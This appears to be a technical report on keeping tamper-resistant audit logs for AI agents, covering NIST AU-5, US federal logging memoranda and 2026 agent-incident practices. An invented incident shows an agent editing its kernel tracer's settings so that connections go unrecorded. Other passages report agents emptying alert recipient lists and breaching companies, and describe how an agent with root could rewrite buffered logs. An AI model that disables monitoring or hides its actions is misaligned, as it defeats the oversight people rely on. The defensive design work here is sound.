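Tests can themselves stop working. Jing measured how often a system for controlling agents refused to act when a component was deliberately broken, for example when it could not write to its ledger (its audit log). The rate fell from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent after a software change because one of the simulated faults no longer took effect, not because the system had become less safe. An unexplained change in a test result is therefore worth investigating even when nobody has reported a problem.

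### Losses under heavy load

A log may be complete when activity is light but lose entries when it is heavy. Jing's system recorded every stage of every action when it handled them one at a time. It lost entries only when several processes wrote to the ledger at once. With four writers, 22 per cent of entries disappeared and twelve lines contained damaged entries.

The software that read the ledger skipped malformed lines without warning, so its users could not tell that anything was missing. A custodian should count unreadable lines and investigate any increase, because each line may once have been a valid entry.

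Jing eliminated the losses by allowing only one process to write at a time, making each entry a single write, and forcing the data onto the disk before continuing. The ledger lost nothing in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which a build server recording 20 events a second could probably tolerate but a much busier one might not. All the measurements come from one Windows machine, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere. An organisation should run its own test at well above its normal load.

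Test events are a poor way to detect partial losses of this kind. If a fault loses a fraction q of entries at random, the chance that n test events all arrive is (1 − q)ⁿ. At Jing's two-writer loss rate of 9.66 per cent, a single test would miss the fault about nine times out of ten, and the custodian would need 30 tests for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. At a loss rate of 0.1 per cent, the custodian would need about 3,000. Sequence numbers are much more efficient because every real entry acts as a test.

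A growing log can also slow down the system that depends on it. In Jing's original design, finding a recent record among 50,000 took about 164 milliseconds because the program read the whole ledger each time. The build server would reach 50,000 entries in 42 minutes. If the gateway searched once per event at that point, each second's events would require 3.3 seconds of searching, and a queue would form. Jing reduced the search to under a millisecond by reading the ledger backwards from the newest entry.

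### Buffering, slowing down and stopping

Once the custodian knows that logging has failed, somebody has to decide what the agent may do until logging recovers. The four main responses suit different faults.

| Response | Where it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer entries locally | The connection to storage fails briefly | The buffer fills, or an agent with root changes its contents |
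| Slow the agent down | Logging works but cannot keep up | Work takes longer, and unrecorded events remain unrecorded |
| Fail closed: stop the agent | Nothing can record what it does | Useful work stops, including urgent repairs |
| Fail open: let it continue unrecorded | Stopping would cause more harm than a missing record | Nobody can later establish what it did |

An agent with root could alter log entries while they are in the buffer. The build server's one-gigabyte buffer fills in about seven hours, by which time it holds some 500,000 entries. A long interruption is therefore a security risk even if no entries are lost.

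When the buffer is full, the collector has to overwrite old entries, refuse new ones or make the agent stop. Microsoft's collectors overwrote the oldest entries. This suits performance statistics, where recent values matter most, but in an audit log, an agent that generates enough routine activity could overwrite the record of an earlier release. Refusing new entries is no better, because everything the agent does afterward goes unrecorded. An audit log's buffer should raise an alert when it is half full, after about three and a half hours, and the harness should stop the agent well before it fills.

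The harness can slow the agent down by delaying each tool call until the number of waiting entries falls below a limit. This works best for temporary surges. If the build server produced 40 events a second while the collector could process only 20, halving the agent's pace would keep the log complete.

### NIST's control for logging failures

AU-5, in NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to alert chosen people or roles within a set time when its logging fails, and then take any further actions it has decided on in advance. NIST counts software and hardware errors, faults in the mechanism that captures events, and full storage as failures. Its examples of further actions include overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down, and stopping record generation.

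Under AU-5, the organisation chooses whether a system fails open or closed when logging fails, and it may decide that an alert is enough. Stricter requirements are available as enhancements.

| Enhancement | Requirement |
|---|---|
| AU-5(1) | Warn people when log storage reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity |
| AU-5(2) | Send real-time alerts for chosen types of failure |
| AU-5(3) | Reject or delay network traffic above a limit that reflects log storage capacity |
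| AU-5(4) | Shut the system down fully or partly, or reduce what it can do, unless another way of logging exists |
| AU-5(5) | Provide another way of logging if the main one fails |

NIST's baselines include AU-5 for systems at every impact level and add the first two enhancements for high-impact systems. None of the baselines includes AU-5(4), so even a high-impact system can meet its baseline while letting an agent keep running without being recorded.

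For the build server, an organisation might fill in AU-5 by requiring an alert to the custodian's on-call engineer within two minutes and an immediate hold on deployments. It should also define a missing test event as a failure. Otherwise, a team that considers only NIST's examples could decide that AU-5 does not apply to the filter that discards deployment entries, because the filter is neither broken nor out of space.

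### Deciding which actions may continue

Whether an agent may act before its log entry is safely stored can depend on whether the action can be undone. The agent should not take an irreversible action until storage outside its reach has acknowledged the entry. It may take a reversible action once the entry has reached the local buffer. If nothing can record the agent's actions, the harness should stop it.

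| Action | Storage is working | Only the local buffer is working | Nothing can record the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile code or run tests | Continue | Continue until the buffer reaches its limit | Stop |
| Edit code under version control | Continue | Continue until the buffer reaches its limit | Stop |
| Publish a release, send an email, make a payment or delete customer data | Wait for an acknowledgement, then act | Hold | Stop |

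One reason to stop even reversible actions when nothing can record them is that people can't undo an action unless they know that it happened and what it changed. Version control will usually show which code the agent edited, but if the agent also changed a setting elsewhere on the machine, nobody may know to restore it. The change could then become permanent even if it would have been easy to reverse.

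Some actions are also harder to undo than they look. The company can replace version 4.8.1 of the billing software with 4.8.0 in a few minutes, but it cannot easily undo a day of wrong bills. Reading a file changes nothing, but if the agent sends confidential contents to an outside service, nobody can undo the disclosure. The gateway should classify actions using a fixed list that the custodian controls, because an agent under pressure to finish might classify them as easier to undo than they are.

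Letting an agent keep running when logging fails (failing open) is reasonable if stopping it would cause irreversible harm. For example, an agent that keeps a hospital's backup power running should not switch off because a log server is full. The organisation can still restrict the agent to the few actions that keep the system safe, and record them in a second, simpler log if possible, until a person takes over.

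### Can anyone stop the service by breaking the log?

An obvious objection to failing closed is that anyone who can fill the logging system's storage or cut its connection could stop every agent that depends on it. This would give attackers a new way to disrupt the organisation.

The damage is usually smaller than this suggests because stopping the agent does not stop the service it works on. If the build agent stops, customers can still use the billing software. At ten releases per eight-hour day, a two-hour logging failure delays two or three of them. The delay does more harm if one of these is an urgent security repair, and the organisation should have a procedure for that. For example, two people could approve the release, an engineer could install it by hand, and the custodian could record their decision.

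An organisation can also make logging less likely to fail by limiting how much each source sends, so that one machine can't fill the storage they all share. It can add a second collector on another network so that important actions can continue when the first collector fails. The hold can apply only to irreversible actions, while compiling and testing continue with their events stored in the buffer.

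Failing open has a worse weakness because it lets an agent or intruder act unrecorded by disabling logging first. If the system fails closed, disabling logging also blocks the action they wanted to hide. They can still cause a delay, but a delay is temporary and easy to notice, while an unrecorded release may go unnoticed and be permanent.

Operators are a more difficult problem, because a team that loses several hours of work to a faulty collector will want to turn off the rule that stopped its agents. This is a good reason to leave the rule under the custodian's control and to make the logging system reliable enough that people will tolerate the rule. If logging works 99.9 per cent of the time, failing closed stops agents for about half a minute in an eight-hour day. At 99 per cent, it stops them for nearly five minutes, and a team might start looking for ways around the rule.

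### Getting the alert to somebody

The software that checks for missing heartbeats should run on the custodian's side, because on the build server it would stop working along with the machine, and an agent with root could silence it. Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to change who receives the alerts. In October 2026, one of the OpenAI agents had the alerts' recipient lists emptied, so the alerts didn't reach anyone who could act on them.

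The alert should also not depend on the system whose failure it reports. Graphisoft's *Azure Monitor experiencing delayed metrics and alerts* (2025) reproduces a Microsoft notice about a fault on 12 September 2025. Several nodes of Azure Monitor, Microsoft's monitoring service, degraded and delayed its measurements, so the service paused its evaluation of alerts to avoid sending false ones. The pause was sensible, but it meant that a monitoring fault had also disabled alerts. An organisation that relies on such a service needs a separate one to check that it is still working, even if the second only checks for a heartbeat from the first.

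At least two people should receive alerts about logging failures, and one should be outside the team that runs the agent. If nobody confirms an alert within, say, ten minutes, the system should call somebody else and keep the agent's deployments on hold. A daily test alert at a known time also helps because the recipient will notice if it does not arrive.

Some organisations use an AI system to sort alerts before a person reads them. The system might dismiss a logging failure as a duplicate, or follow an instruction hidden in a log entry. Missed heartbeats and failed tests are rare and easy to describe, so these alerts can go straight to a person.

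### What US agencies must now do

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets logging rules for civilian federal agencies. Its 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, required agencies to keep very large quantities of logs.

OMB's director replaced it on 22 May 2026 with memorandum M-26-14. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, writes that some of the old requirements were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new ones focus on monitoring events as they happen and investigating suspected break-ins. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, with timestamps from synchronised clocks. The logs must also help establish who acted, what data they accessed, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's privileges changed.

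M-26-14 requires automated alerts for suspicious activity but does not explicitly require an alert when logging fails. Other federal rules still require agencies to meet AU-5, but an agency that worked only from the memorandum could overlook that duty.

The memorandum's maturity model measures coverage by counting machines and software, not events. To reach the "Advanced" level, an agency must inventory at least 90 per cent of a system's assets and have the required logs for at least 90 per cent of those inventoried. An agency could therefore qualify with logs from 81 per cent of the system's assets, or about 90 per cent at the top level, where both thresholds are 95 per cent. A build server that sends every entry except deployments might still count as covered. Vought also expects agencies at the "Advanced" level to evaluate their detection rules routinely, which could reveal such a gap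 if they use test events.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture, on 20 August 2026, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). The memorandum's deadlines run from that date. Agencies have 90 days, until 18 November 2026, to submit a logging plan, and 320 days, until 6 July 2027, to reach the "Advanced" level.

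Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes CISA's warning that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless if entries arrive too late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps. An appendix to the guidance is a checklist for testing whether a logging plan works in practice, which private companies can also use. One of its questions is whether the organisation can detect when its logging has degraded. An organisation should answer this by deliberately causing a failure, for example by adding a filter that drops one type of test event and timing how long the custodian takes to notice.

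CISA also advises against keeping the only lasting copy of a log in a central search and alerting system, because the system can remove detail when it processes incoming entries. A separate copy of the original entries lets a custodian find out whether a missing event disappeared before or after it reached the search system.

NIST's general guide to log management, SP 800-92, may also change. In 2021, OMB's *M-21-31* told the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, to add the memorandum's logging requirements to the guide's next revision, but OMB has since withdrawn the memorandum. Scarfone and Souppaya's 2023 draft was a proposed revision of the guide. MeriTalk reports that NIST's newer plans, which concern AI, could lead to updates or extra resources on telemetry, model life-cycle events, data origins, and forensic evidence. NIST has set no deadlines for this work, so organisations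 running agents now will have to choose their own failure signals and response times.

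## How the parts work together in one deployment

A full pipeline for the build server needs machines under several owners. The agent's tools, a kernel tracer and a collector all run on the build server, where the agent has root. The harness runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot log in to. A platform team runs the gateway, which holds the deployment token, and a network team runs a sensor that monitors all traffic in and out of the build server. The custodian has its own cloud account, which contains a receiving server, a redaction filter, locked storage and the software that looks for missing entries.

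### Why the steps come in this order

Each entry goes through seven steps: capture outside the agent, redaction, numbering and chaining, forwarding, storage, verification and alerting. The table shows what goes wrong if an organisation swaps two neighbouring steps.

| Swapped order | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Redact, then capture | The program that removes passwords can also remove actions before any independent record of them exists |
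| Chain, then redact | Removing a credential breaks the chain, so the custodian must accept either a failed check or a readable credential |
| Forward, then chain | The chain preserves whatever arrives, including damage from the journey |
| Store, then forward | Entries wait on the build server; with one upload a night, up to 576,000 are at risk instead of about 100 |
| Verify, then store | The check covers what arrived, not what the custodian kept, so a failed write goes unnoticed |
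| Alert, then verify | People respond to forged entries and hear nothing about missing ones |

In practice the order is a little less strict. The capture program should number each event before any filter can discard it, and only the hash has to wait for redaction. Urgent alerts shouldn't wait for verification either. If the custodian verifies entries once a minute, an entry recording an unapproved deployment should still raise an alert as soon as it arrives, and the system can send a correction if the entry later fails verification. The custodian should also store entries that fail and mark them clearly, because they may be the best evidence of tampering.

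Redacting entries twice, once on the build server and again at the custodian, breaks the original chain because the second filter changes entries that the build server has already chained. The custodian therefore has to check the build server's chain on arrival, run its own filter, and then start a new, permanent chain over the entries it stores.

The custodian should then delete the build server's hashes and record only that, for example, entries 187,300 to 187,400 arrived intact. If it kept the hashes, a reader could guess a weak password, put it back into the redacted entry, and check whether the entry's hash matched. Without the hashes, though, an auditor has to trust the custodian's record of what arrived.

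Redacting before storage also partly conflicts with CISA's advice against keeping only a processed copy of an event, since redaction is a form of processing. Keeping sealed originals resolves this for uncertain matches. When the filter exactly matches a known credential, the value is removed permanently, as intended.

### An invented incident

Suppose the build server makes 12 outgoing network connections a minute. The kernel tracer records each connection and the program that made it. Every ten minutes, the custodian compares the tracer's count with the network sensor's.

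- **10:02.** A network test keeps timing out, and the agent suspects that tracing slows it down. It edits the tracer's settings, and connection entries stop. Heartbeats continue. The sequence has no gap, because the tracer numbers only the events it records, and total volume falls by just 1 per cent.
- **10:06.** The test still fails. The agent prints a settings file that contains the password for a shared test database. The harness records the output and passes it to the model. About five seconds later the entry reaches the custodian, whose filter recognises the password and replaces it with a fingerprint, 5c1b. The custodian's on-call engineer and the database's owner receive an alert.
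- **10:08.** The database's owner cancels the password.
- **10:10.** The comparison finds 120 connections in the sensor's record and 24 in the tracer's. The system alerts the on-call engineer and the agent's operator, and the gateway holds all deployments.
- **10:15.** The engineer finds that the tracer's settings differ from the approved copy. The operator stops the agent.

The custodian controlled the approved settings and would have received an alert if anybody had changed them. But the agent used its root access to change the working copy on the build server instead. The tracer was still logging file changes and recorded the edit at 10:02, but nobody had written an alert rule for that file. Such a rule would have cut the detection time from eight minutes to a few seconds.

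The tracer missed 156 connections in 13 minutes, and nobody can recover those entries. Without the network sensor, the custodian would have depended on its hourly test events, and the loss could have grown to about 720 connections.

An investigator can tell who changed the settings, because the harness recorded the tool call on a machine the agent did not control. In its written reasoning, the agent mentions the slow test but not avoiding observation, and this omission is weak evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid observation. A search for 5c1b finds the password in only one entry. The database's own log shows no login from an unfamiliar address before 10:08, and no successful use of the old password afterwards.

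The investigator cannot tell which program made each of the 156 connections. The sensor recorded 153 going to the gateway, an internal package store and the test database. The other three went to a public package registry shortly after 10:06 and carried 9 kilobytes of encrypted data out of the build server. The harness recorded the agent installing a package at 10:07, which probably explains these three connections. But 9 kilobytes is more than enough to carry a password, and the tracer entries that could have ruled this out are missing.

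The database's log is more useful here than any record from the build server, because it shows no sign that anyone used the password elsewhere before it stopped working. The investigator can therefore put a limit on the harm without determining whether the password left the machine.

### What each failure leaves exposed

| Failure | Prevention | Detection | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised agent with root on the build server | The agent has no access to storage, and the gateway holds the deployment token | The build server's entries disagree with those of the gateway, sensor or deployment service | About 100 entries in transit, and any event that only the build server records |
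| Compromised collector | Its key can only add entries, and the custodian approves its software and settings | Missing numbers, invalid tags, failed test events | Everything it forwards is readable to the intruder, who can also add false entries |
| Faulty redaction rule | The custodian tests each rule on fake credentials and harmless identifiers | The redaction rate changes, or a test credential gets through | Credentials that no test resembles, and evidence with no sealed original |
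| Network cut | A second connection | Missed heartbeats, within 60 to 90 seconds | Entries in the build server's buffer, about 12,000 after ten minutes |
| Dishonest custodian | Compliance-mode locks and a second administrator | Witnesses, and comparison with the deployment service's own record | Private data in the log, and entries the custodian changes before chaining them |

These failures can also occur together, and an agent with root could cause some of the combinations on purpose. For example, it could cut the build server's connection to the custodian and then rewrite the entries waiting in the buffer. Forward-integrity tags would protect entries written before it gained root, but not later ones. The gateway has its own connection to the custodian, though, and would hold deployments once the heartbeats stopped. The agent might hide what it did on the build server, but it could not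 use the outage to publish software.

Preventing the custodian from changing entries before chaining them is harder. If the gateway and the deployment service keep copies of their own entries for several months, an auditor can compare them with the custodian's version. Entries from the kernel tracer have no second copy to compare.

### When redaction and monitoring affect each other

If the custodian's redaction filter crashes, new entries keep arriving at 20 a second. Dropping them would let anyone who could crash the filter create a gap in the log. Passing them on unredacted could put working credentials into storage that nobody can erase.

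The custodian should instead encrypt each entry on arrival and write it to a temporary holding area. That copy is durable and out of the agent's reach, so the custodian can acknowledge the entry then, which keeps the exposure window at about five seconds. When the filter recovers, it decrypts the waiting entries, redacts them and passes them on in order. A full day's entries take about 1.2 gigabytes, so space is not a serious constraint.

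Alert rules that use structured fields, such as the tool name and the result, can keep running during the crash, but rules that search free text have to wait. The permanent chain also stops growing, though the custodian can still send a witness the number of waiting entries and a hash of the encrypted file. That hash is safe to share because encryption adds random data, which prevents anyone from using the hash to test guesses about the entries.

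A single malformed entry might crash the filter every time it restarts. After three attempts, the system should set that entry aside, still encrypted, and continue with the others. An intruder could use this to keep an entry out of the readable log, so the system should raise an alert whenever it sets one aside, and two people should then open the entry.

A change in the rate of redaction can reveal a problem. In the example with 3,444 redactions a day, the filter removes something about seven times a minute. If redactions occurred at random times, the chance of two minutes without any would be less than one in a million, so a gap that long probably means the filter has stopped working or something is bypassing it. Real redactions come in bursts, so the custodian should use past logs to decide how long a gap should trigger an alert. A sudden rise could come from a new leak, an overly broad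 rule or an agent flooding the log.

The total number of redactions can hide important changes. A faulty rule that removes the version number from all ten of the day's deployments raises the total by only 0.3 per cent. If the custodian counts redactions separately for each rule, that rule's count rises from zero to ten. A redaction fault can also look like a logging fault. If a rule starts removing request numbers, the custodian can no longer match the log with the deployment service's record, and the comparison will show ten releases as missing even though they are in the log.

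Alerts should be redacted like the log, because they may go to email, a chat channel, several phones and a ticketing system, and an agent may be able to read some of these. The system should build each alert from the redacted log entry and include the type of credential, its fingerprint and the entry number. If a detection program has to read unredacted text, for instance to look for prompt injection, it should return a label rather than an excerpt.

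The same principle applies when an AI model summarises the log. According to Help Net Security, CISA's logging guide treats AI outputs as derived data rather than authoritative records of events, and CISA wants agencies to preserve the link between the outputs and the original records. Anyone who can go back to the log entries can then still find an event that the summary omits.

The custodian can use a test credential to check redaction and monitoring at the same time. Once an hour, the custodian's test program prints a fake token and a harmless package fingerprint on the build server.

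| What reaches storage | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Token replaced, fingerprint intact | None |
| Token readable | The filter missed it |
| Both replaced | A rule is too broad |
| Nothing | Capture or forwarding failed |

The test should also confirm that an alert arrives and does not contain the token. Each token should be new, random and absent from the filter's list of known credentials, or the test would check only exact matching. If the filter misses a token, the copy left in locked storage will not grant access to anything. The deployment service can also raise an alarm if anyone tries to use a test token, because they must have copied it from the output or the log.

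### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their operators' control. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, although National Law Review notes that they can also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

The agencies want operators to keep agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs. The example deployment does this for stored logs but not for the kernel tracer, whose settings the agent could edit. Moving the tracer outside the agent's virtual machine would fix this. The agencies also recommend limiting network traffic to a strict list of permitted destinations and routing all of it through a monitored gateway. If the build server had reached the package registry through a gateway that recorded each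 download, the three unexplained connections would have been much easier to interpret.

The agencies also call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. The deployment's harness log, hash chain and locked storage serve this purpose.

In an investigation, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the agents should cross-check those facts. Wijk and colleagues would probably not have met the second requirement, because they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse OpenAI's agents.

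The Vanguard USA reports that the practices also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. This goes further than NIST's AU-5, which lets an organisation decide that an alert is enough. In the invented incident, the gateway held deployments automatically, but the agent kept working for five more minutes until a person stopped it. A stricter policy would stop the agent as soon as two records differed by more than a set amount. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop said that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a reason to prefer automatic responses.

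Before restarting an agent, an operator should rebuild from verified copies and confirm that monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work.

1. The custodian copies the server's disk and memory as evidence. The memory may contain live credentials and the current tagging key, so the copy needs strict protection.
2. The operator rebuilds the server from a known image, and the custodian starts a new log with a new key.
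3. The custodian sends a test event of every type through the pipeline and confirms that a stop command works.
4. An engineer repeats the 10:02 edit and times how long the custodian takes to notice.
5. A manager decides whether to restart, and records the risk that remains, including the three connections.

The fourth step follows the agencies' suggestion to replay an incident against the strengthened controls. It is the easiest step to skip because the fault already appears to be fixed. The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before activity resumes, so the team facing the delay does not make the final decision.

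Keeping this much evidence can conflict with privacy duties. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile it with their retention schedules and data-minimisation obligations before an incident.

### Identity and affected third parties

The TechRadar article criticises the practices mainly for leaving identity out of the layers to monitor and for neglecting organisations that other people's agents attack. Its author, a co-founder of Mitiga, has a commercial interest in persuading ordinary companies that they need more protection.

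The document omits identity from its monitoring list but covers it elsewhere. It recommends limiting agents' access and cancelling the credentials they have used. ExecutiveGov reports that the document also refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. NSA (2026) and CISA also backed the earlier *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which recommends strong identity management.

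Even so, identity records should be on the monitoring list, because a company that followed only the current list could miss the most useful evidence. In the invented incident, the database's login record contained information that the host and network records lacked. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's own workshop wanted stronger governance of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. They also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that has access to several connected services. For example, isolating a build agent's machine may not be enough if the agent has already copied a token elsewhere.

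The criticism about third parties is also partly fair. Under the practices, the operator should notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. An affected company is therefore entitled to expect some help, but the document contains no advice for it on keeping its own evidence. The instruction to cancel credentials covers only those "under the organization's control", so the affected company has to cancel its own.

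Late notice makes this worse. The TechRadar article says that a fabricated tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. A company that kept its logs for 90 days would have lost the Gemini evidence before it heard about the breach. The article counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. It puts the true number at over 80, based on the author's own tally.

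Even companies that run no agents therefore have a reason to keep access logs for more than 90 days. Six months would have covered all the delays the article lists.

### Costs and a minimum version

One build server produces 420 gigabytes of logs a year, which is cheap to store. The cost depends mostly on how much of this the organisation can search immediately. Vought calls such logs "searchable", and calls logs "retrievable" if somebody must first prepare them, such as by moving them out of an archive. The table uses illustrative prices of 30 cents per gigabyte a month for searchable storage and 2 cents for an archive.

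| Searchable | In the archive | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | $126 |
| 6 months | 6 months | $67 |
| 3 months | 9 months | $38 |

Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* says the US government's old memorandum required 12 months of active storage for priority logs, and suggests that private companies use the new, shorter periods as a reference point. The new baseline is the six-month arrangement in the table. The memorandum's maturity model requires only three months of searchable logs at its "Advanced" level. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) quotes CISA's view that keeping everything in expensive storage is often "unnecessary and unsustainable". The difference in cost hardly matters for one build server, but for a hundred it would be thousands of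 dollars a month.

Staff time will probably cost more. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours a week reviewing settings changes, answering alerts and checking failed tests, that comes to nearly $900 a month. False alarms and slow approvals add to this cost.

A team of five engineers with no security staff could start with a much smaller version.

1. Give the agent a short-lived token for each session, and make sure that it cannot change the deployment service's code or log.
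2. Run the harness on a different machine from the agent's tools.
3. Copy both logs within seconds to a separate cloud account. Somebody outside the team, such as the finance director, should hold its administrator credential.
4. Record only approved fields, and remove known credentials from free text before locking the storage. Use governance mode until the filter works reliably.
5. Send a heartbeat every 30 seconds and a test event with a fake token every day. Alert two people if either fails, and hold deployments until somebody has found out why.
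6. Compare the two lists of deployments every evening, and email the day's last hash to an outside accountant.

CISA offers a log-management platform called Logging Made Easy, which could provide the dashboards and searches. The team would still have to run it somewhere the agent cannot reach.

This version leaves out kernel tracing, the network sensor, sealed originals and witnesses. In the invented incident, it would still have caught the password at 10:06, and the database's log would still have shown whether anyone used the password. But the investigator would have had no record of the 156 connections or their destinations. A gateway that holds the deployment token is probably the best first addition, since it keeps the token away from the agent and can refuse a release when logging fails. If the agent handles customer data or can make payments, the team should install the gateway before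 the agent starts work.
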